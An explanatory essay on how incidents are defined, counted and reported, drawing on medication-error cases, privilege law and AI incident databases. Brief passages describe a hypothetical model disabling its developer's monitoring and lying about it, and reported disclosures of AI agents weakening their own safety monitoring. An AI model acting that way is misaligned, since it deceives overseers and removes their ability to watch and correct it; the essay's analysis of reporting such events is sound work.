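Legislators and database editors have defined AI incidents in several ways. Staff at the Egyptian hospital sorted 1,467 medication errors by how far each one got, so their data can illustrate how much the choice of definition matters. The table shows the hospital's total under a rough equivalent of each AI definition.

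| What counts | Total | Nearest AI definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, near misses and errors that reached a patient | 1,467 | AIID's incidents plus its "issues" |
| Errors, including those stopped in time | 1,354 | AIID's incidents |
| Errors that reached a patient | 659 | No close match |
| Errors that caused harm | 21 | The OECD's incidents |

The EU's count would be lower still, because only "serious" harm qualifies. AIID uses "issues" for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) say in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the editors plan to align this category with the OECD's "hazards".

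Suppose a model switches off its developer's monitoring during ordinary use and then lies about it to an engineer, but nobody is hurt. This isn't a serious incident under the EU AI Act, because the definition requires actual harm. In California it could be reportable under SB 53's clause on deception, but only if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company judges that potential harm itself and has an interest in the answer.

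In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes a way to make the judgement more predictable. Before releasing a powerful model, the developer would write down its reasons for believing that the model doesn't threaten national security. For example, it might claim that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Any event that weakened such a claim would be an incident, whether or not it caused harm.

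This gives developers and regulators something specific to check events against, and it would include near misses. But they could still disagree about whether an event "weakens" a claim, and a developer that made vague claims would have fewer incidents to report. For the definition to work, regulators would have to review the claims before release. The definition would also cover only threats to national security, so the case of the wrongly fined driver in Surrey would need a different scheme.

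### Three ways to sort an AI incident

AIID hosts several taxonomies because its editors accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The table compares three of these taxonomies and gives a possible classification under each for the incident in which a camera read "KNITTER" on a shirt as a number plate.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Main categories | The camera |
|---|---|---|---|
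| CSET | The harm | Tangible or intangible; already happened or possible; type of harm | Financial loss if the driver paid the fine, and perhaps a near miss if not |
| GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures) | The technical cause | The system's purpose, its technology and what failed, each "known" or "potential" | Purpose known; technical failure only "potential", since outsiders have not seen the logs |
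| MIT | The kind of risk | Who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and when; seven subject areas | Caused by the AI, unintentional, after release; a system failure |

The three taxonomies help answer different questions, so using all of them does no harm. Sidhu and colleagues make the same point and contrast the taxonomies with conflicting legal definitions, which cause problems because companies' duties depend on them.

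Finishing the labeling is harder. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels. GMF also fits only incidents with a technical failure, which excludes a deepfake that works as its maker intended. A taxonomy built around current technology also ages quickly. Sidhu and colleagues note that one designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

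Researchers keep adding classification schemes. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails? (2025)* sorts 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC into 13 types across four stages of a system's life. It also records who was responsible and who disclosed the problem, which most earlier schemes omitted. Each new scheme may improve on the last, but adding one doesn't make it easier to compare incidents from one year to the next.

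### What AIID's editors found hard

Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring difficulties, of which timing is the most basic. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. A pharmacy form has a field for the date of the error, but no single date would be right for this case.

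Some harm is visible only across a large group of people. One AIID entry concerns claims that YouTube recommended more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. It's hard to name any one viewer whom the recommendations harmed, so an editor who requires an identifiable victim would leave the case out. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are among the hardest to compare with others.

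Editors also have to decide whether the AI caused the harm, which strictly means deciding whether the harm would have happened without the AI's behaviour. Often nobody can know. If an AI medical scribe omits a symptom and the doctor then misses the diagnosis, the doctor might have missed it anyway. If the logs are incomplete or a customer has modified the system, even the developer may be unable to tell. Compulsory reporting would therefore reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

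NCC MERP's wording "may have contributed" is a practical way around this problem, but GMF's "known" and "potential" labels are better because they keep the doubtful cases separate. A hospital could use the same labels for AI involvement instead of a single tick box. Staff could choose "potential" when they suspect the software but can't prove it, and an investigator could later upgrade or drop the label.

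The remaining difficulty, repeated failures, affects every count of incidents and comes up again below.

### Agreement between people and language models

CSET's annotators rewrote their definitions, examples and procedures several times. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Paeth and colleagues don't report a kappa for agreement between annotators. Annotators were especially uncertain about intangible harm, since they often couldn't tell whether it had occurred or only might have.

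Language models now do much of the sorting. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that applied MIT's categories to all of AIID. A language model first summarises the news reports about an incident, lists the harms and assigns the categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm from that list alone. Mylius separated the steps because commentary in the original articles had led to misclassifications. Human graders might benefit from the same precaution, since an article's indignant tone can make a small harm seem large.

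Spot checks suggested that the software's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for countable ones, which again suggests that people and software agree best on plain facts.

The two pharmacists in the example agreed 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.5, so Mylius's result does not establish 80% reliability. Kappa can't be calculated for Mylius's tool without knowing how the ratings were distributed. A one-point difference can also matter a great deal. MIT lets users filter its charts for severe or catastrophic incidents, those rated 4 or above, so the filtered charts omit an incident rated 3 that should have been a 4.

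MIT has more recently stated that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the statement doesn't include a figure. If two experts agree with a kappa of 0.6, a classifier with the same level of agreement will still put many incidents in a different category from the one the experts would choose.

Software has some advantages over a changing group of human graders. It can relabel the whole database in one run when the categories change, and Mylius's tool stores a short reason for every decision so that others can find its mistakes. But software's errors may all be in the same direction, whereas those of a hundred graders partly cancel out. A new version of the underlying model may also be stricter or more lenient than the last. If a database used one version for 2025 and another for 2026, an apparent trend in severity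 might only be due to the change of version.

An inexpensive test would resolve much of this uncertainty. Two people could independently label 200 incidents and publish the kappa for each category, and the software could then label the same 200. Users would then know which charts to trust. The test would need far fewer people than Forrey and colleagues' test, in which 101 volunteers filled in a survey. AIID could probably find two people among its editors and the nearly one hundred named submitters it had in 2024.

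### One flaw in a thousand deployments

AIID's editors have not settled whether a repeated AI failure is one incident or many, and their entries are inconsistent. Some crashes involving the same car model have separate entries. But one entry covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, because the reports lacked the details editors needed to separate the accidents.

Suppose a flaw in an AI medical scribe makes it drop the word "not" from some notes. A thousand clinics use the scribe, each ends up with ten wrong notes, and the errors harm 200 patients. All the following counts are correct.

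| Unit | Count | What the count is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | 1 | Deciding what the developer must fix |
| Clinics affected | 1,000 | Deciding whom to warn |
| Wrong notes | 10,000 | Estimating how often the product fails |
| Patients harmed | 200 | Measuring the damage and compensating people |

Counting flaws instead of wrong notes can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one company's AI scribe has a single flaw that produces 10,000 wrong notes, while a competitor's has 50 flaws that each produce one. The competitor has 50 times as many flaws but 1/200 as many wrong notes. A customer should probably care more about the wrong notes, though an engineer could learn more from the 50 flaws.

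How a company counts incidents could also decide whether the law applies. The EU AI Act covers "serious harm to property", among other things. If a faulty pricing system overcharges 1,000 small firms by €500 each, a company that treats every firm as a separate incident may find no serious harm. If it treats all the overcharges as one incident, the loss is €500,000. Regulators should define in advance what counts as one incident, because a company that chooses its own unit has an obvious reason to choose the smaller one.

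AIID has proposed a partial solution, which is to treat an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. An editor can attach a variant to the existing entry instead of writing a new one. Medication safety has long done much the same, though less formally. ISMP lists tramadol and trazodone once as a confusing pair of names, regardless of how many pharmacies have mixed them up.

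A log for AI deployments could give each known flaw a number and attach that number to every event the flaw causes, with separate fields for the clinic, the wrong output and any harm. Users could then produce whichever of the four counts they needed. But somebody has to recognise that two events share a cause. A clinic that finds a missing "not" can't tell whether the model, a recent update or its own microphone caused it, so the clinic should record the event and the developer should assign the number. Until the developer does, the regulator can only make a provisional count.

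## Surveys, prosecutions and lawsuits as evidence on blame

A clinic can classify an error such as a missing "not" only if somebody there records it. The usual explanation for why people don't report errors is that they fear blame, and most of the evidence for this comes from asking them. Two American prosecutions allow a rougher test of that explanation, because they suddenly made admitting errors look more dangerous.

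### What staff say

The largest surveys come from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which studies patient safety for the US government. Its 2024 hospital survey had 284,036 respondents at 445 hospitals. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, only 64% said that after a mistake, leaders treat staff fairly, support them and try to learn from what happened. According to AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database*, these figures do not represent the whole country, because hospitals choose whether to submit their results.

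A second survey, in AHRQ's *2026 SOPS Medical Office Survey Database Report* (2026), covers 25,040 people at 2,081 doctors' offices. In the average office, 68% said that staff never or rarely feel their mistakes are held against them, and 80% said that staff are usually or always willing to report mistakes they see. The other 32% on the first question think staff feel blamed at least sometimes, so at least 12% must think that staff feel blamed at least sometimes and are still usually or always willing to report.

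Offices also differ widely. In the lowest-scoring tenth of offices, at most 33% of respondents gave the reassuring answer about blame, while in the highest-scoring tenth all of them did. Some of that spread is due to chance, because offices averaged only about 12 respondents.

Pharmacists describe the same worry. Alex Dar Santos, who manages a pharmacy in British Columbia, told Mui, a writer for the province's pharmacy association, that new pharmacists first see reporting as a way to get into trouble. Dar Santos said the fear fades once they learn that nobody uses the reports to punish them. Certina Ho of ISMP Canada told Mui that people also disagree about whether an "anonymous" report hides the reporter's identity from the regulator, the chain's head office or the colleague who enters the data. A promise that the regulator won't know who reported does little to reassure a pharmacist who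 fears head office. But the pharmacists who answered Ontario's consultation mostly objected to the cost and inconvenience.

Not knowing how to report errors can keep staff from reporting them, even when they don't fear blame. Arhin, Henneh and colleagues (2026), in *Medication error reporting in Ghana*, surveyed 2,078 doctors, nurses and pharmacy staff at five teaching hospitals. They found that 62.6% knew a reporting system existed, 46.8% knew how to get the form, and 29.7% had ever filled one in. Only 23.6% said they always reported errors on it.

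If everyone who had filed a form knew how to get one, and everyone who knew how to get one had heard of the system, then 53% of the staff had never reported because they didn't know about the system or how to get the form. Another 17% could have reported but never had. Fear could explain why only that 17% didn't report, and some of them may have had no error to report. Arhin and colleagues recommend a non-punitive culture, citing other research on fear of blame, but they did not measure fear. Showing staff where to find the form would be an easier first step.

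Surveys like these measure what people feel, or what they think their colleagues feel, but they can't show how many more reports a hospital would receive if staff were no longer afraid. A nurse who never got round to reporting may prefer to mention fear, while a frightened nurse may tick "too busy" because it feels safer. Measuring the effect of fear would require changing how afraid staff are and seeing how the number of reports changes.

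### Jail for a missed check

In 2006 a pharmacy technician at an Ohio hospital prepared chemotherapy for a young girl, Emily Jerry. The solution should have contained 0.9% sodium chloride but contained more than 20%. Eric Cropp, the pharmacist who checked the technician's work, did not notice the error, and Emily died.

In PSQH's *An Injustice Has Been Done* (2009), ISMP president Michael Cohen described Cropp's working conditions. The pharmacy's computer was down when Cropp arrived, so orders had piled up. The pharmacy was short-staffed, and Cropp had no time for normal breaks. A nurse had asked for the solution at once, although a witness said afterward that nobody needed it until much later in the afternoon.

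Cropp pleaded no contest to involuntary manslaughter, and prosecutors dropped a reckless homicide charge, according to Pharmacy Times' *Eric Cropp Discusses Medical Error That Sent Him to Prison*. In 2009 a judge sentenced him to six months in jail and six months of home confinement, followed by probation, community service and a $5,000 fine. The state pharmacy board had permanently revoked his licence.

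Cohen was not neutral, because he had spoken to Cropp's lawyers and written to the judge asking for leniency. Emily's mother, by contrast, asked the court to imprison Cropp. Cohen predicted that clinicians would now ask, "Why disclose errors and risk going to jail?" The article came out within weeks of the sentence, too early to know whether he was right.

The prediction also has a gap, because Emily's death would have exposed the error whether or not anyone filed a report. The criminal sentence therefore hardly changed the extra risk of reporting a fatal mistake, and it gave no reason to hide a near miss.

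Ohio responded with a law requiring training and certification for pharmacy technicians. Cohen knew of no state effort to tell other hospitals what had gone wrong.

### RaDonda Vaught and the hospital that kept quiet

The second prosecution is a better test because the nurse, RaDonda Vaught, had reported the error herself. In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ordered Versed, a sedative, for Charlene Murphey, a patient who was anxious about a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into the drug cabinet, which listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. When nothing came out, she used an override that opened a larger list, typed "VE" again, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles.

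Vaught missed several warnings, including one on the bottle's cap, gave Murphey the drug and left her alone. Murphey died. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026) reports that other nurses testified at the trial that staff could use overrides to get round delays while the hospital was upgrading its technology. In Marx's terms, the override looks like at-risk behaviour, but the missed warnings are harder to classify.

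Vaught reported the error promptly, and the hospital fired her. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, the hospital did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. It told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes and did not mention vecuronium. It reached a settlement that barred Murphey's family from discussing the death publicly. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip.

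In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing or neglecting an impaired adult. The judge gave her three years' probation. The state nursing board had at first taken no action, but by then it had revoked her licence. Patient advocates asked the federal inspector general to investigate the hospital and two regulators over the unreported death, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Patient advocates demand accountability for medical error in RaDonda Vaught case*.

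Nurses could draw an alarming lesson from the fact that the person who followed the reporting rule lost her career, while the organisation that broke it paid a settlement.

### Did the verdict reduce reporting?

The American Nurses Association warned that the conviction would discourage nurses from reporting errors. For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses at one academic hospital between May and July 2022. All of them thought the publicity might affect whether nurses report errors promptly. Some described other changes in their work, such as refusing spoken orders and waiting for the doctor to enter them in the chart, even if that delayed treatment.

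Only eight nurses took part, and they volunteered through posters and word of mouth. They talked about what nurses might do, and nobody compared their answers with the hospital's reports. Their fear may also have predated the verdict. Paradiso (2022), in *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, writes that nurses already expected to take the blame for faults in the system. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite a Washington State Nurses Association survey taken about a decade earlier, after another widely publicised fatal error. Half of the nurses surveyed thought an error would count against them, and close to a third hesitated to report.

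The few figures from after the verdict do not show a fall in error reporting. A year later, two large hospital groups, Hackensack Meridian and Cleveland Clinic, said their staff were reporting more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*. But Covid had eased, and Hackensack had made its reporting form easier to reach and started a good-catch award, which could also explain the increases. Hospitals where reporting had fallen sharply might have been less willing to talk to a journalist.

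AHRQ's surveys of doctors' offices give a longer series. One group of questions, including the two on blame and willingness to report, covers how openly staff discuss errors. The average favourable score was 72% in surveys from November 2019 to October 2021, 73% over the next two years, most of which came after the verdict, and 74% over the two years after that. Different offices took part each time, and their staff may have felt that a case about a hospital drug cabinet didn't apply to them. Still, if the verdict had frightened American health workers in general, the scores would probably have fallen at least slightly.

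The prediction that a well-known prosecution discourages people who were never at risk from reporting errors therefore remains unproved. Researchers could test it by comparing monthly report counts at hospitals in Tennessee and elsewhere, from well before March 2022 to well after. Kentucky allows the opposite test, because in 2024 its legislature gave health workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors. If fear of prosecution greatly reduces reporting, Kentucky hospitals should now receive more reports than similar hospitals in neighbouring states.

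The prosecution made public the details that the hospital's settlement had been designed to keep private. The two largest makers of drug cabinets have since changed their machines so that users have to type more letters of a drug's name. That doesn't justify a conviction, but it complicates the claim that only blameless reporting produces lessons.

### What the Patient Safety Act protects

Congress tried to reduce the fear of lawsuits with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which gives legal privilege to the error analyses that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. A patient's lawyer generally can't demand those analyses, but the privilege doesn't cover the medical record or the basic facts.

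The Act also forbids employers to punish someone for reporting in good faith, but it doesn't forbid them to punish the error itself. The Act offers little protection from prosecutors, because a judge can release privileged material for a criminal trial after finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

Courts have disagreed about how far the privilege reaches. In 2004 Florida voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients a right to see records of harmful medical incidents. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the federal Act did not protect incident reports that Florida law required hospitals to keep. A federal court in Florida later held that the Act overrides demands under state laws such as Amendment 7, according to Smith Hulsey & Busey's *Federal Court Upholds PSQIA Protections for Hospital Critical Self-Analysis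 Work Product*. The firm had filed a brief supporting the hospitals.

A 2024 ruling shows that the privilege can protect an employer sued by a former employee. Tara Loux, a doctor, sued her former employer, BayCare, for discrimination, and a trial judge ordered BayCare to hand over its quality files and referral logs. A federal appeals court told the judge to withdraw the order (Brasher, 2024). The judge had assumed that documents must exist solely for safety reporting to be privileged, but the appeals court found no such condition in the Act. Katten's *11th circuit rejects sole purpose argument as basis for denying privilege protections* quotes the court's reasoning that an organisation may use the protected material internally for any purpose, including discipline.

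So an employer can use a protected analysis against an employee who may be unable to obtain it. In practice, such a law can protect mainly employers, even though people defend it as a way to make workers feel safe.

It is unclear whether the privilege has increased sharing. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports a survey of a random sample of 600 hospitals, 79% of which replied. Over half worked with a patient safety organisation, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future harm. This is decent evidence that hospitals like the programme, but it doesn't show how many reports they would have shared without the privilege, and nobody counted preventable harm before and after they joined. The American Medical Association's *Confidential patient safety information threatened in Florida court case* argues that weakening the privilege could stifle sharing, but that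 is a prediction. The long dispute in Florida could have tested it if anyone had compared what hospitals shared there with what hospitals shared elsewhere.

### Lawsuits and the records AI companies keep

AI developers have no equivalent of the Act, and McGregor argues that candour therefore exposes them to costly lawsuits. Anyone who sues over a defective product must show that it caused harm. An incident record describes harm, and plaintiffs can demand it during discovery, when each side in an American lawsuit hands over relevant documents. The record is more useful to plaintiffs if the engineers have explained the cause frankly. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar suits were pending.

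McGregor also gives company lawyers a reason to keep records. If AI products are getting safer, an incident log is the best way to prove it.

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examines 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, comes closest to measuring companies' silence. Since 2023 the database's editors have marked cases in which an organisation or person allegedly responsible publicly acknowledged the incident. Only 5.8% of new incidents had such a response. Anonymous makers of deepfakes don't account for all of the silence, because many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system also drew little or no formal response. Fear of lawsuits is one possible reason, but a company may also see no benefit in replying, or may reply somewhere the editors don't look.

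Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

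Refusing to keep a log would not have prevented suits like these, because the people harmed, or their families, already knew about it. It might have left the states with less evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it would also have made it harder for OpenAI to show that it had acted on that knowledge.

The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is closer to what McGregor describes, because the agency wants the records. In mid-October it confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes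 to how it designs its models.

None of this has visibly stopped disclosure so far. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October, six days after the states sued, it described two more in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). But OpenAI may have prepared those accounts before the suit, and six days is very little time for a lawsuit to change what a company discloses. Companies could also start disclosing less without anyone noticing, because outsiders can't count the incidents a company decides not to write up.

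### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Developers' employees have their own reasons to keep quiet. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

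The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and employees can break it while doing what they believe their work requires. A fair process would establish whether comparable colleagues had shared similar material with METR and whether anyone had objected. It would also matter who investigated, since OpenAI investigated its own employees and, as Dekker would point out, has an interest in where the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is drawn.

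The fear that the dismissals will discourage staff from raising safety concerns or contacting outside evaluators is so far unconfirmed. OpenAI could test it by publishing how often staff did each before and after October. Steady numbers would be reassuring, though a fall would not prove that the dismissals caused it.

### Does just culture extend to companies?

McGregor wants AI to adopt aviation's "blameless" culture. The argument for not blaming an individual engineer who makes a slip is the same as for a nurse, but it is much weaker for the engineer's employer.

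A nurse who hides an error gains nothing beyond avoiding punishment. A company that hides a fault can keep selling the product, avoid the cost of repairing it and keep its customers from moving to a competitor. At Vanderbilt, the nurse reported her error and the hospital concealed it. Vanderbilt is not an AI company, but its conduct shows how the incentives of individuals and institutions can diverge over one event.

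A just culture excuses the individual because somebody else, usually the employer, takes responsibility for fixing the system. If the employer is excused too, nobody is responsible for the fix unless a regulator or a court can require it.

But even a careful developer can miss a fault in testing, especially in a system that people use in millions of different ways. Fining the developer for every such fault would discourage it from looking for them. A regulator could reasonably treat a fault that good testing would have missed differently from one the developer knew about when it sold the system. It would then judge companies by the risk they knowingly took, which is Marx's principle.

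But that principle applies to punishment, not compensation. When a nurse makes an honest mistake, the hospital or its insurer can still pay the patient. If a law forgave an AI company its honest mistakes and also freed it from paying for the damage, the people harmed would bear the losses while everyone else benefited from the lessons. Just culture can therefore reasonably limit a company's fines, but it doesn't justify reducing the compensation the company owes to people it has harmed.

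### The case for privilege and the victims' case against it

Supporters of privilege argue that without it, the company's lawyers will tell the engineers not to write the analysis at all. The victim would then have no more evidence than with privilege, and nobody would learn anything. Under the Patient Safety Act, the victim can still obtain the facts and is denied only the hospital's private analysis of them.

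Victims can reply that they often can't get the facts. Murphey's family could not speak publicly, and the official record gave the wrong cause of death. Outsiders learned the truth because an insider disclosed it. Florida's voters evidently thought patients should see more than hospitals wanted to show them.

The victims' argument is even stronger for AI. A hospital patient has a medical record, which the privilege doesn't cover, and can ask another doctor to read it. A person misled by a chatbot may have the conversation, but the company holds the details of the model's version, its instructions, its safety test results and earlier complaints about the same fault. A privilege copied word for word from medicine could cover nearly all the evidence a victim needs.

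Some compromises would reduce the problem. A law could protect a company's analysis of why a failure happened but require the company to preserve the logs and give them to the person affected. It could protect the analysis only if the company promptly tells that person about the failure, much as England's 2018 defence for pharmacists normally requires the pharmacy to tell the patient. The protection could end if the company conceals the failure or misleads a regulator. To avoid the BayCare problem, the law could also deny protection to any analysis that an employer uses to discipline its staff. Otherwise, a safety researcher who sued over being dismissed might be unable to see the analysis that led to the dismissal.

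### What aviation and rail suggest about protection

Aviation is the usual evidence that protecting people who report errors from punishment works. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had nearly done the same, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports, but pilots had little reason to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

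NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA adds a protection more valuable than secrecy. Under its advisory circular on the scheme, a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days normally escapes a fine or suspension, provided that there was no accident or crime and the pilot has a clean record for the previous five years. Because controllers and radar may well have spotted the violation already, reporting it reduces the pilot's risk of punishment, whereas in the earlier model of the decision reporting usually adds to that risk.

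The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and NASA collects those reports too. But only 23 of some 800 American railroads, or about 3%, joined. They employ a larger share of the industry's workers than that, because Amtrak is a member and most of the 800 are small. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the large freight railroads promised to join, but they then hesitated because they wanted to keep the power to discipline some of the workers who reported.

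The two schemes differ mainly in who has to give something up. Pilots mostly fear the FAA, which gave up some of its own power to punish, while train drivers mostly fear the railroad, which has to agree before its workers can take part. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of aviation workers, so a pilot or mechanic also has more than one way to report.

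Like the train driver, an AI developer's employees fear their employer. A voluntary scheme that needed the employer's signature would probably attract the companies with the least to hide, so protection would do more if employees could report to an outside body without their employer's permission. California's SB 53 partly provides this by protecting certain safety staff who work for the largest developers and warn the authorities of serious dangers.

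Protection for the company itself has a different weakness, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a developer finds a fault. Reporting it to an outside body would cost the developer $2 million in repairs and lost sales, and bring a 30% chance of paying $10 million in lawsuits. If the developer stays silent, it faces a 10% chance of being found out, which would cost it $20 million.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
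|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 2 + 3 = $5 million | 10% × 20 = $2 million | Silence |
| Privilege halves the expected cost of lawsuits | 2 + 1.5 = $3.5 million | $2 million | Silence |
| An extra $20 million penalty for concealment | $5 million | 10% × 40 = $4 million | Silence |
| Both | $3.5 million | $4 million | Reporting |

With these numbers, neither privilege nor a penalty is enough alone, but the two together are. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 30% would also work, even without privilege or a new penalty, because the expected cost of silence would then be $6 million. That chance depends on audits, outside evaluators with access to the logs, and employees who can talk to them without losing their jobs.

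## Case histories of reports that led to fixes

Reporting a fault doesn't fix it, whether the reporter is a developer or a pharmacist. Reporters can make some fixes themselves, such as moving two bottles apart, but most fixes need somebody who never saw the error, such as a manufacturer, a regulator or a software company. Reports reached such people in four medication cases, but hardly anyone measured what happened to the errors afterwards.

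### Strong fixes and weak ones

ISMP ranks fixes by how little they rely on people's memory and attention. The examples in the table apply its ranking to the tramadol mix-up.

| Rank | Kind of fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forcing functions and constraints, which make an error impossible or very hard | The software refuses a drug search of fewer than five letters |
| 2 | Automation | The doctor's electronic order fills in the drug's name, so nobody retypes it |
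| 3 | Standard procedures | Every branch of the chain stores the two drugs on separate shelves |
| 4 | Reminders, checklists and double checks | A sticker on the shelf warns of the similar name |
| 5 | Rules and policies | A written policy tells technicians to read the whole name |
| 6 | Education and information | The manager holds a training session on similar names |

The ranking comes from general knowledge of how people work with equipment, not from trials comparing the six kinds of fix. It is still a sensible default, because a tired technician can overlook a sticker but will notice when a search box requires more than three letters.

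The strong fixes also tend to be under someone else's control. A pharmacy manager can hold a training session tomorrow but can't rewrite the dispensing software. A pharmacy that acts only on what it controls will therefore tend to choose the weaker fixes at the bottom of the table, however good its reports are.

### Potassium chloride leaves the wards

Hospital wards used to stock potassium chloride, a treatment for low potassium, as a concentrate in small vials, which nurses diluted before use. An undiluted injection can stop the heart within minutes, and the vials looked much like those of the harmless salt water that nurses use to flush drips.

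The early fixes were weak. American standards came to require a black cap and a printed warning to dilute the drug, but these help only if the nurse looks at them, and patients continued to die. In February 1998 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, devoted its first safety alert to the problem. It had reviewed ten deaths in two years. Eight of those patients had been injected directly with the concentrate, and in six of the eight cases someone had mistaken the vial for another drug.

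The alert advised hospitals to take the concentrate off the wards. From 2003 the commission made removal one of its national safety goals, so a hospital that ignored the advice put its accreditation at risk. The commission heard of few such deaths afterwards.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds because hospitals mostly chose which deaths to report to the commission. Researchers who evaluated a similar English alert from 2002 found that hospitals quickly removed the concentrate from general wards, but the researchers didn't count deaths. Still, it is hard to doubt that removal prevents mistakes, because a nurse can't pick up the wrong vial if it isn't on the ward. The danger remains in places such as intensive care, where many hospitals kept a stock for emergencies.

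Ten reports were enough to bring about a fix once they reached a body that hospitals had to obey. ISMP had been publishing warnings about the same drug for years, but it could not require hospitals to act on them.

### Vincristine moves into bags

Vincristine is a cancer drug meant to be injected into a vein. If a doctor injects it into the fluid around the spine, the patient nearly always dies. Some patients need a different drug injected there on the same day, and when both drugs arrive in syringes, a doctor can easily pick up the wrong one.

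In 2000 the British government reported that at least 13 patients had died or been paralysed since 1985 because a drug was wrongly injected into the spine. Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old in Nottingham, died in 2001 after the same mistake with vincristine, a chemotherapy drug meant for a vein. England then restricted who could give spinal chemotherapy and told hospitals to keep it apart from intravenous chemotherapy. In 2007 the World Health Organization, which knew of 55 such cases with vincristine worldwide since 1968, recommended giving the drug from small infusion bags instead of syringes. England required the bags for adults and teenagers from 2008. A bag with tubing is hard to mistake for a spinal syringe, so the change is near the top of ISMP's ranking.

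In 2014, ISMP made giving vincristine in bags the first of its recommended best practices for American hospitals, but it could not require them to comply. Some hospitals hesitated to switch because vincristine damages tissue if it leaks from the vein, and a bag takes longer to run in than a syringe. The FDA had the power to change the drug's official instructions and eventually removed the directions for using a syringe.

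ISMP knows of no accidental spinal injection from a bag. That is reassuring, but the English record makes it hard to tell how much the bags have helped. England has apparently had no death of this kind since Jowett's, about seven years before the bags became compulsory. At the earlier rate of 13 cases in about 15 years, England would have expected six in those seven years, and the chance of seeing none would be well under 1%. If only half of the 13 involved vincristine, the chance would still be only about 5%.

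The 2001 rules probably worked, even though ISMP ranks rules among the least effective safeguards. They were unusually strict and covered a rare procedure that few staff perform and everyone knows is dangerous. Hospitals would struggle to enforce similar rules for a task that staff repeat hundreds of times a day. The bags would still protect patients in a hospital that had become lax about the rules.

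### A new name for Brintellix

The FDA approved Brintellix, an antidepressant, in September 2013. Pharmacists and doctors soon confused it with Brilinta, which prevents blood clots. By the summer of 2015 the FDA had received about 50 reports of the confusion, and in July it warned health workers. In some cases a pharmacy had dispensed the wrong drug, but none of the reports described a patient taking it.

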